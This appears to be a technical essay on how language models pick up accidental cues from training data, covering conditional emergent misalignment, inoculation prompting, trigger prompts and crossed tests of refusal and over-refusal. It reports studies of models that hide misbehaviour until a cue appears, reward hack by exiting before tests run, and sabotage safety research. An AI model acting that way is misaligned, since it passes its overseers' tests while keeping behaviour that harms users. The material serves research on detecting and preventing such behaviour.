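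Changing the style of a request without changing its content gives stronger evidence. In one of the maths datasets used to train Tülu 3, 65% of the replies use a Python library for algebra, and 23% of the requests contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other maths datasets. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it makes up the output. When the researchers added LaTeX commands to maths questions, Tülu 3 used the library 50% more often and got fewer answers right. The model had since been trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers, but this hadn't removed the habit.

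The researchers also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a dataset used to train Tülu 3 to extract facts from a text and reply with "YES" or "NO". Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, often just a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2, answered both versions about equally well. A model's benchmark score can therefore depend on whether the questions resemble one of its training datasets.

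### How 250 examples taught a model to deny true inventions

The clearest evidence of cause comes from a dataset of about 11,000 requests used to train Tülu 3 to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't invent. For example, the reply to "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" is that he didn't. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

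Those 250 examples are less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's 940,000 training examples. But if the rest of the data contains few questions in that form, nearly all such questions in training called for a denial. The form would then predict a denial about as well as the falsehood does, and it would be easier to detect, because recognizing the falsehood requires knowing who invented what.

Murray and colleagues tested this by training models with varying numbers of false-invention examples and added questions about true inventions, with correct answers. Removing false-invention examples and adding true ones each lowered the rate at which the models denied true inventions. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions. Removing the rest of the push-back dataset also lowered the rate of false denials, so examples in other formats had also made the model more likely to contradict people.

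The fix resembles using matched harmless requests to reduce refusal triggers. Tülu 3 also has its own refusal trigger. Its data contain several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the trained model refuses a range of harmless questions about that phone.

A developer can't count on a larger model or further training to remove these habits. The three versions of Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, share their SFT data, and all three learned the accidental patterns, the smallest most consistently. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the patterns and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which.

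### Misalignment behind a cue

A style can also become the cue for behaviour that is never acceptable, unlike contradicting users or writing code, which are fine in the right context. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with undisclosed security holes, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. Mixing the bad examples with good ones seemed to prevent it, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the misbehaviour can remain after this mixing and appear only when a prompt resembles the bad data.

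In the first experiment, every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves, and every other recipe was safe. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on datasets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Then they asked eight open questions unrelated to recipes, each in a generic version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

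With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions, but it gave some to sea-related versions of them. In the three versions that the researchers single out, the rate of misaligned answers was 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% for making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% for choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to generic questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

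The second experiment mixed insecure code with good answers to ordinary chat requests. The researchers asked the same eight generic questions, with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The last row of the table comes from a third experiment, in which they trained the model on insecure code first and on good chat data afterwards:

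| Training data | Model | Misaligned without the coding prompt | Misaligned with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

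For GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data made almost no difference to the answers given with the coding prompt. This makes sense if the model learned to misbehave based on the prompt's style. The good examples were ordinary chats, so requests that looked like the coding data nearly always came with insecure code, whatever the proportions. Adding chats gives the model evidence against misbehaving in general, but hardly any against misbehaving when the prompt looks like code. If this explanation is right, adding secure answers to the same coding requests should reduce the misbehavior much more than adding chats.

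Training on good data afterwards worked far better than mixing it in, with misbehaviour under the coding prompt at 0.41% rather than 22.3%. That 0.41% was about ten times the rate without the coding prompt, and it came mainly from two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues rightly stress that the model passes the standard tests while keeping some of its misbehaviour, but the reduction is still very large. The experiments weren't designed to compare the two orders of training, so the gap may partly reflect different amounts of data.

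MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues had already found the pattern in a more realistic setting, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Their models learned to reward hack, or get a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. The models then became misaligned more broadly and even sabotaged safety research. The researchers next gave them safety training from human feedback on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment then disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agentic tasks, where the model works through a job with tools. A model that behaves well only in chats does as well in chat-based training and tests as one that behaves well everywhere, so neither could reveal the difference.

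### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting. The trainer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. In Anthropic's standard example, a model learns from solutions that cheat on test cases, and the training prompts tell it to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the MacDiarmid study, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

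A toy experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the counterintuitive idea that asking for bad behaviour can lead to less of it. All the training replies were in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English afterwards.

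The usual explanation is that the instruction leaves training with less to change. In the logistic example earlier, the size of each training step was the probability the model still gave the wrong label. Suppose a model would cheat 1% of the time by itself and 90% of the time when told to. The first training step on an example of cheating then has size 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. The instruction already accounts for most of the behaviour, so training does less to make the model cheat in general. In the discussion of an Anthropic post also called *Inoculation prompting*, a project member gives a similar explanation. He first thought the instruction worked by keeping the model obedient, but now thinks it works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona.

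The instruction could also work as a cue. If it accompanies every bad example, the model can learn to misbehave only when the instruction is present. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization, and report in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can stop a behaviour from carrying over to cases where that prompt is absent.

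Conditionalization isn't the whole explanation, because prompts that ask for the bad behaviour (inoculation prompts) work better than fixed prompts that don't (placebo prompts). *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared the two kinds in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, a larger reduction than placebo prompts achieved. Some of the protection remained even when the researchers put the instruction back. Inoculation prompting therefore seems to work both by leaving the model with less of the bad behaviour and by making the behaviour depend on a cue.

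Through conditionalization, wanted behaviour in the same examples can also become tied to the instruction. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next weakens this tie and brings the wanted behaviour back in ordinary use, but Riché and Warncke found that it also brings back some of the unwanted behaviour.

### When the instruction becomes a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual reply format. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine out of ten models almost never did.

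Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%, well above that of the models without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the Hitler persona back in a substantial share of replies, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. The results varied greatly between training runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. With a second inoculation prompt, which worked much better, only very similar prompts revived the persona. A developer therefore can't predict from one instruction's success how well another will work.

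A prompt can trigger misaligned behavior without resembling the inoculation instruction. The researchers inoculated models against insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Those models later gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". These harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

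In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what the effective triggers have in common. They used the same malicious-assistant instruction to train Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the instruction restored. Because the instruction is an explicit request for malice, some of the increase may just be the models following it.

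For many test prompts, the researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began to reply and measured how similar they were to the average activations on the inoculated training examples. In the smaller model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly a prompt revived the misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the meaning of the text. In a second task, where the suppressed behaviour was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for meaning. The researchers picked the layer of the network with the strongest correlation, which may have inflated the correlations for activations, and they didn't test whether changing the activations changed the behaviour. Still, because a developer knows which instruction the training used, measuring this similarity is an easy way to choose prompts worth testing.

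A cue that never occurs in ordinary text might avoid accidental triggers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new symbol to a model's vocabulary to stand for a "quarantine" mode. They trained the model on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave in this mode and behave normally elsewhere. Then they trained it to give risky advice, with the symbol in the system prompt.

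Without the symbol, the model gave risky advice on 21% of test questions, compared with 49% for a model with the same system prompts but no such documents. But telling the first model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised its rate to 51%, and "sandbox mode" raised it to 38%. Before the training on risky advice, none of these prompts had this effect. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more than the new symbol did.

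O'Brien and colleagues found that a dataset's style can also act as a cue in reinforcement learning. They rewarded models for giving dangerous advice and, in the same replies, for obeying exact formatting rules, such as avoiding exclamation marks. After training, adding similar formatting rules to test questions made the models trained with the symbol more misaligned, but barely affected those trained with ordinary inoculation prompts. The researchers suggest that when a prompt explicitly requests bad behaviour, the request explains the bad replies well enough that models learn little connection between those replies and the format.

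### Whether to use it

The best results for inoculation prompting come from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own replies. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat nearly every time and became broadly misaligned. With an added instruction that cheating "is considered aligned behavior in this case", it still learned to cheat but scored about the same on misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers also tried training the model beforehand on 56,000 documents containing the same message. The model then described cheating more favourably, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than without either remedy.

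Dubiński and colleagues tested whether two features of reinforcement learning, training on the model's own replies and training with written reasoning, might explain why inoculation works better there. They trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. With the instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own replies and 21.6% after training on another model's. After training on its own replies, harmless and opposite versions of the instruction no longer triggered misaligned answers. In similar tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 also showed a large improvement, but Qwen3-32B didn't. Written reasoning helped too. With the instruction restored, DeepSeek's rate was 18.4% in the standard version and 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning that explained why the wrong answer was wanted. The same examples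 without the reasoning gave 6.3%.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, did not reproduce the benefit. They trained models to reward hack and found that average misalignment was highest with an instruction that asked them to hack. They acknowledge that low rates and wide margins of error make this hard to interpret. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports a different limit. A model that stops endorsing a user's false claim still has to give the right answer, and inoculation seldom taught it to do so.

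A change to the method reduces the trigger problem. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied data in which nearly every reply shows a wanted and an unwanted behaviour together, such as French text in capital letters. They picked out the 5% of examples without the unwanted behaviour and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data. They gave these examples varied ordinary prompts and used the inoculation prompt only for the rest.

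In all six tests, including clean examples without the inoculation prompt made the unwanted behaviour less common under prompts that didn't ask for it, compared with inoculating every example. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation prompt helped less. The clean examples help by showing the model what to do when nobody has asked for the bad behaviour. A bad reply among the supposedly clean examples does much more harm than a clean reply among the inoculated ones, so inoculating is the safer choice when a trainer is unsure about an example.

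*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes another remedy, further training in which the model sees the old instruction again and learns to reply as it would without it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) instead replaces the instruction with a removable set of extra weights that produces the bad behaviour during training. This left much weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting did, though the overall size of its advantage is uncertain.

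Recontextualization, a related method from Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), uses two different prompts. The model writes its replies under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, and the trainer then pairs those replies with a prompt that permits the misbehaviour and trains the model on them. This trains the model to behave well even when the instructions would let it misbehave, and the discouraging prompt means there are fewer bad replies for it to learn from. However, the replies no longer match their prompts, which could make the model worse at following instructions.

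Inoculation makes the most sense when the trainer can't remove the bad behaviour from the data, either because nobody has detected it, as with some reward hacks, or because it runs through most of the useful examples. It takes almost no effort, and under ordinary prompts it usually leaves a less misaligned model than doing nothing. But it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe, because other companies' system prompts for a released model will sometimes resemble the inoculation instruction by accident. Training on clean replies to the same requests is better when they are available. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' tests, models trained only on clean replies showed less of the unwanted behaviour, on average, than models trained with even the improved form of inoculation.

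## Testing which feature the model learned

A model can refuse nearly every harmful request in a test and answer nearly every harmless one by relying on a word or a format rather than harm. To find out what it relies on, a tester needs requests in which harm and the suspected shortcuts vary independently, including combinations that were rare or absent in training. Statisticians call this a crossed or factorial design.

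### The procedure

1. List the intended feature and its rivals. The ranking of candidates made before training is a good start, and an automated search for misplaced behaviour can add more. Some rivals lie outside the wording of the request. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), refusals depended partly on whether the prompt came with an image, and *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tried 15 personas for the user.

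2. Choose a set of basic tasks and write a version of each for every combination of features, changing as little else as possible.

3. Give the model every version, with the system prompt it will have in use, and record how often it refuses.

4. For each feature, subtract the refusal rate without it from the rate with it. Do this separately for each setting of the other features, then take the average.

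Suppose a developer does this with a model trained on the invented refusal data, using harm and the violent word as the two features. The first row of the table gives the model's refusal rates in per cent, and the others give the rates that simple rules would produce:

| | Harmful, word | Harmful, no word | Harmless, word | Harmless, no word | Effect of harm | Effect of word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
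| The model | 98 | 55 | 40 | 2 | 55.5 | 40.5 |
| Refuse if harmful | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuse if the word occurs | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Refuse only if both hold | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuse if either holds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Harm raises the model's refusal rate by 58 points when the word is present and by 53 when it is absent, or 55.5 on average. The word raises the rate by 43 points for harmful requests and 38 for harmless ones, or 40.5 on average. The model learned to use both features, and the word has almost three quarters as much effect as harm.

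A test drawn from the training mixture would hide this. In the mixture, 380 of the 400 harmful requests contain the word and 588 of the 600 harmless ones don't. The model would refuse (380 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.55) / 400 = 95.9% of the harmful requests and (12 × 0.40 + 588 × 0.02) / 600 = 2.8% of the harmless ones. A hundred requests held out at random would include about two harmful ones without the word and one harmless one with it, too few to reveal a pattern. After release, the model would refuse 360 of the 900 harmless requests about frozen programs and aphids.

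The four separate rates are needed to distinguish the last two rules in the table, which have identical average effects. One rule answers any harmful request in mild language, and the other refuses everyone who wants to kill a frozen program.

An effect can also disappear when a rate is already at its limit. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a model refused every harmful prompt, whether or not it contained alarming words, but it refused 59% of harmless prompts that contained such words and 8% of those that didn't. A test using only harmful prompts would have shown no effect from the words.

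The number of combinations doubles with each extra yes-or-no feature, so six features make 64. Estimating each feature's average effect doesn't require a large sample of every combination, because each prompt counts towards all six comparisons. With ten prompts per combination, there are 320 prompts with each feature and 320 without it. That is too few to detect a rule that needs two features together, so the tester should follow up with a larger test of only harm and its strongest rivals.

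### How many prompts

The number of prompts needed in each cell (each combination of features) depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To tell a refusal rate $p_1$ from a rate $p_2$ with 80% power at the 5% level, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

prompts per cell. For 10% against 20% this gives 196, or about 200. Gaps as large as those in the example would show up with a few dozen. Asking whether the word matters more for harmless requests than for harmful ones means comparing two differences, which takes roughly twice as many prompts per cell for a gap of the same size.

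The formula assumes that prompts are independent, but paraphrases of one prompt are not, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the next. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models five wordings of each of 115 ambiguous requests and judged whether the replies were safe. On average, the five replies were all safe for 53% of the requests, all unsafe for 21%, and mixed for the rest. If the wordings had been independent, with about two thirds of all replies safe, nearly nine in ten requests would have had mixed results.

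These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between two wordings of the same request. With $m$ wordings per request and correlation $\rho$, the effective sample is the number of prompts divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Two hundred prompts made from 40 requests in five wordings therefore give about as much information as 53 independent prompts. Paraphrases are still useful for checking that a result doesn't depend on one phrasing, but the tester should calculate the margin of error from the number of underlying requests. Similarly, repeated replies to one prompt improve the estimate for that prompt but provide little information about others.

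Claims about groups of models need evidence from several models for the same reason. *RefusalBench* estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for others. The 95% interval ran from 15 to 30 when the analysis grouped replies by prompt, and from 6 to 78 when it grouped them by model. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, since the comparison rests on only 18 models.

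### Filling every combination

Some combinations are hard to write, particularly harmful requests without alarming words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tried to replace the word that most influenced refusal with a synonym not associated with harm. For a quarter of the harmful prompts, no such synonym existed, as with "bomb" or "self-harm". Another 11% failed checks on the rewritten text. A crossed test therefore can't fully separate the word from the harm when the harm can't be described in mild language.

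Replacing a word with a synonym, where one existed, lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points in the eight open models tested. Replacing one word in harmless prompts that a model had refused lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points. Prompts chosen because a model refused them tend to be refused less often on a second test by chance, so the researchers also replaced an unimportant word in each prompt as a control. That changed refusals by at most 2 points.

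Adding a word is a less clean test than replacing one. Zhang and colleagues appended offensive or violent words to harmless prompts, and in nearly all the refusals that followed, the model treated the extra word as part of the request, so it was in effect responding to a different request.

If the harmless prompts in a test are full of protective wording, such as requests to explain security measures that prevent a crime, a model can pass by recognising that wording. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refused such prompts, but refused about 18–20% of harmless prompts that were ambiguous and shared sensitive keywords with their harmful partners. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) has better test examples, such as a question about competitive games that uses the word "shoot", and pairs of prompts about the same event in which one asks for an explanation and the other for advocacy.

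Guessing which words to test is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues expected educational, professional or fictional wording to lower refusals, but none of it did. Style words such as "whimsical" lowered refusals on harmless prompts by 30 points. A tester who had tried only the expected words in harmful and harmless prompts would have concluded that harmless-sounding vocabulary has no effect.

### What existing tests can separate

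In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, small groups of test examples that differ slightly in wording but have different correct answers. Comparing two examples from a set shows whether the intended feature changes the model's decision when nearly everything else stays the same. It doesn't show whether a shortcut affects the decision when the intended feature stays the same. For example, a model that refuses requests only when they are harmful and contain a violent word passes every pair in which both requests contain the word.

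Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to reward models in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*. Their test, Contrast Instructions, pairs similar requests that need different replies, such as questions about the primary colours in subtractive and additive colour models. Given one request, the reward model should score that request's reply above the other's. Models with 7 billion parameters did this 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.8% for the researchers themselves. The same models ranked 75.6% of ordinary test pairs correctly. Training on examples in the contrast format raised accuracy on Contrast Instructions to 64.2%, but accuracy on ordinary pairs rose only to 76.6%, so ordinary accuracy barely reflects this ability.

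Shen and colleagues also held the reply fixed and checked whether the reward model scored it higher with the right request. The result was 49.4%, but this is weak evidence of failure. Scores for different requests aren't comparable, because each request can add its own constant to them. A test for refusals can avoid the problem. For a harmful request $x_1$ and its harmless partner $x_2$, compute

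$$D = [\,r(x_1, \text{refusal}) - r(x_1, \text{answer})\,] - [\,r(x_2, \text{refusal}) - r(x_2, \text{answer})\,]$$

using the same two reply texts both times. Only $c(x, y)$, the part of the score that depends on both request and reply, remains. $D$ should be large when the requests differ in harm and close to zero when they differ only in the violent word. The answer has to be general enough to suit both requests, such as an opening sentence that agrees to help.

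XSTest, the oldest dedicated test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and 200 unsafe ones that contrast with them. It mostly covers the two columns of the table with the word. The invented model would refuse 40% of the safe prompts, so XSTest would expose its over-refusal but wouldn't detect its failure to refuse harmful requests in mild language. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, in ten categories, and a separate set of toxic ones. The two sets aren't matched, so they can differ in many ways besides harm.

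Recent scores on these tests vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found in November 2026 that Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of OR-Bench's hard subset. The subset contains about 1,000 prompts that even strong models find difficult, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often the model refuses ordinary users. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models, mostly from earlier generations, on the full set. Refusal rates ranged from 0.04% for Mistral 7B to 40.7% for Airavata 7B, and how often a model over-refused was unrelated to how often it complied with harmful prompts.

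The reported XSTest rates are probably too low, because the researchers seem to have divided by all 450 prompts instead of only the 250 safe ones. Llama 3 8B's rate is 4.22%, which matches 19 prompts out of 450 but no whole number out of 250, and the same holds for most of the other models. Over the safe prompts alone, Llama 3 8B's rate would be 7.6%.

Other tests keep the task or request the same and change the context. OpenSafeIntent has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of each task, and counts how often a model replies safely to all three. This is more informative than an average, because a model that replies safely to 80% of the tasks in each version might be safe on all three versions for 80% of the tasks, or for as few as 40%. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so Uppaal and colleagues also score helpfulness.

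*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) kept each request the same and varied the described setting. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's summary, it paired each of 450 requests with a safe and an unsafe setting, and about 21 people judged each combination. The setting strongly affected people's judgments. Commercial models often disagreed with them about safe settings, which is consistent with a model responding to the request and neglecting the setting. Because the request is identical in both versions, its wording can't explain a change in a model's judgment, but a word in the description of the setting could. The published comparison covers models' verdicts on safety, which can differ from their decisions to refuse.

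RefusalBench is the closest of these to a crossed test, and has results for more recent commercial models. It puts the same 47 protein-design tasks to a model three times, with a harmless human protein, a protein from a riskier pathogen, and one from a tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. These are refusal rates from May 2026:

| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
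| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% |

The 91.7% given earlier for Opus 4.7 came from a subset of 12 harmless prompts, and the figure here is for all 47. Different judges scored Opus 4.8, so its improvement over Opus 4.7 is uncertain.

Because the tasks and risk levels vary separately, the results also show that the type of task was a strong cue even when the protein was harmless. Four Claude models together refused 10% of the harmless prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing an enzyme. As with the blocked requests discussed earlier, this difference may come from a filter in front of the model. The test also can't separate the effect of a protein's risk from that of its name, since the two always change together.

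### Counting refusals

Some researchers, including Xue and colleagues, count refusals by searching for stock phrases. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of ten strings, including "i'm sorry" and "i cannot". Despite the errors described earlier, phrase matching can work well on blunt refusals. On a sample of 150 prompts, RefusalBench's phrase matcher agreed with a panel of three AI judges 97.3% of the time, and all four of its errors were hedged refusals that it missed.

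A crossed test can tolerate some errors that are equally common in every cell, because they mostly shrink the effects. Errors whose rate depends on a feature are worse, because they can create an effect. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests whether or not they contain the violent word, and a judge mistakes 10% of the answers to requests with the word for refusals. The measured refusal rate with the word is then 11.8%, and the judge's errors make the model appear to have learned a shortcut.

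AI judges learn shortcuts, such as treating a refusal phrase as a sign that a reply is harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, adding such a phrase to the start of harmful replies made all seven judges tested change some of their verdicts to harmless.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges agreed almost perfectly on models' over-refusal rates (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.356). On a test of hateful prompts, one judge put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other put it at 1.12%. Human raters should therefore label a sample of replies from every cell, and the tester should report the judge's error rate for each cell.

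Many replies are neither refusals nor full answers. *The Uncontrolled Variable* describes ten replies that refused in the first sentence and then supplied the harmful content. Zhang and colleagues' method counts such replies as refusals. Replies that don't refuse may still not comply. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a judge found only 62% of a base model's non-refusing replies to unsafe prompts harmful, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would have overstated harmful compliance.

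How a tester counts partial answers can change the measured effect of harm on refusals. Across RefusalBench's models, refusals rose from 20.0% for harmless proteins to 41.8% for dual-use ones, a difference of 21.8 points. If partial answers also count as refusals, the rates are 38.0% and 55.3%, a difference of 17.3 points. It is better to record full answers, partial answers, refusals, and refusals followed by an answer as separate outcomes, and to judge independently how harmful the content is. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes refusals on principle from those where the model lacks the ability or information. If a model refuses because it can't open a link, for example, that refusal shouldn't count towards the effect of harm.

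People disagree about whether a model should refuse some prompts. RefusalBench's paper and its website both score how well a model separates prompts it should refuse from harmless ones, by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its refusal rate on the others. The paper uses the dual-use prompts as the ones a model should refuse, which gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 0.13 out of 1. The website uses 15 other prompts with plainly harmful aims, and the same model scores 0.92. Both calculations are correct, but only the paper's treats legitimate-sounding research on dangerous proteins as something a model should refuse.

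A tester should have several people label the prompts before anyone sees the model's replies, use the prompts with near-unanimous labels for the main comparison, and report the disputed ones separately. The labellers need the same context as the model, plus any facts about the user that affect what is safe. In *Safe for Whom?*, people who knew that a user was highly vulnerable rated advice on health and finance 3 out of 7 for safety, while people without that information rated the same advice 5.

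### What result would be enough

Before testing whether a model learned harm as its reason for refusing, a developer should decide what result would show that it did. A reasonable standard is that harm raises the refusal rate by at least 80 percentage points at every setting of the other features, and that no rival feature changes the rate by more than 5 points at any setting. The invented model meets neither condition.

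To rule out a rival feature, the whole confidence interval for its effect has to lie within 5 percentage points of zero. A statistically non-significant result is not enough, because with 20 prompts per cell, a test would more often than not miss a rise from 10% to 30%. If the true refusal rate is 5% with and without the word, meeting that 5-point limit with a 90% interval and 80% power takes about 325 independent prompts per cell.

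The test prompts should also come from sources not used for training, and include tasks and alarming words that the training data lacked. A model that has learned to answer questions about killing a process may still refuse one about shooting a film. If the claim is about a training method rather than one trained model, the result has to hold across several training runs with different random seeds.

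Passing the test shows that the model follows harm rather than the listed rival features, on the kinds of request tested. An unlisted feature could still explain the result if it separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones in every cell. This could easily happen if one person wrote all the harmful prompts and another wrote all the harmless ones, so each writer should contribute to every cell.

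## Changing the feedback so that the model learns the intended feature

When a test shows that a model refuses because of a format or a word, more feedback of the same kind seldom helps, because the shortcut fits that feedback too. The trainer needs examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The most direct source is contrast pairs, in which two nearly identical requests differ in harm and should get different replies.

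### How many contrast pairs to add

Each contrast pair contains one example that breaks the link between format and harm. That example is the harmless request if the pair is in the attack team's format, and the harmful request if the pair is in an ordinary format. Let $p$ be the share of all examples that break the link. Even if the dataset contains only contrast pairs, $p$ is only $50\%$.

In the earlier two-feature model, harm has scale 1 and format has scale 3. Training starts with a 50% chance for every label, so the first step is

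$$\Delta w_h = \frac{\eta}{2}, \qquad \Delta w_f = \frac{3\eta}{2}(1-2p)$$

On a link-breaking example, harm raises the score of the right label and format lowers it. The net change is

$$\Delta w_h - 3\,\Delta w_f = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big[1 - 9(1-2p)\big]$$

This is positive only if $p$ exceeds 4/9, which would require contrast pairs to make up 89% of the data. In almost any real dataset, the model will therefore start by learning the format.

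Later training steps correct this. Once the model fits the ordinary examples, they barely change the weights, while the examples that break the link between format and harm still produce nearly full-size updates. For any $p$ above zero, the format's influence peaks and then falls, and with enough training, harm determines the outcome in every case.

The model can take a very long time to start getting the link-breaking examples right. With $p = 1\%$, at its worst point in training, it gives the correct label on these examples a probability of only 4%, while getting the other 99% of the data right. Raising $p$ to 5% cuts the time to about 15% of what it is at 1%, raising it to 10% cuts the time to 6%, and raising it to 25% cuts it to under 2%. For the invented dataset of 1,000 comparisons, reaching 5% requires writing 53 new link-breaking examples, and reaching 10% requires 111.

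Giving the link-breaking examples more weight has the same effect in this model as adding copies. A weight of 5 turns a 1% share into an effective 4.8%, and a weight of 80 would make even the first step favour the harm feature. But a language model can memorise ten examples with a weight of 80 without learning anything about harm. It is safer to write more pairs first and use moderate weights to make up the difference.

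The average training error levels off long before the model handles the rare examples, so it is a poor guide to when to stop training. A trainer should hold out some contrast pairs, on tasks that the training pairs don't cover, and continue training until accuracy on the held-out pairs stops improving.

New pairs can also introduce a new shortcut if they all come from one writer or one model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that accidental features are more likely to emerge in preference data from a few pairs of models than from a large and varied pool. As with test prompts, several writers and models should contribute to both sides of the pairs.

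### When the model can't read harm perfectly

The two-feature model assumes that harm is always legible. Suppose instead that the model misreads harm in 10% of requests, and that these errors are unrelated to whether the format is misleading. The best-fitting logistic regression then gives harm a contribution of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ and format a contribution of $\ln((1-p)/p)$:

| Link-breaking share $p$ | Contribution of format | Chance of refusing a harmful request in an ordinary format, read correctly |
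|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | 8% |
| 5% | 2.94 | 32% |
| 25% | 1.10 | 75% |
| 50% | 0 | 90% |

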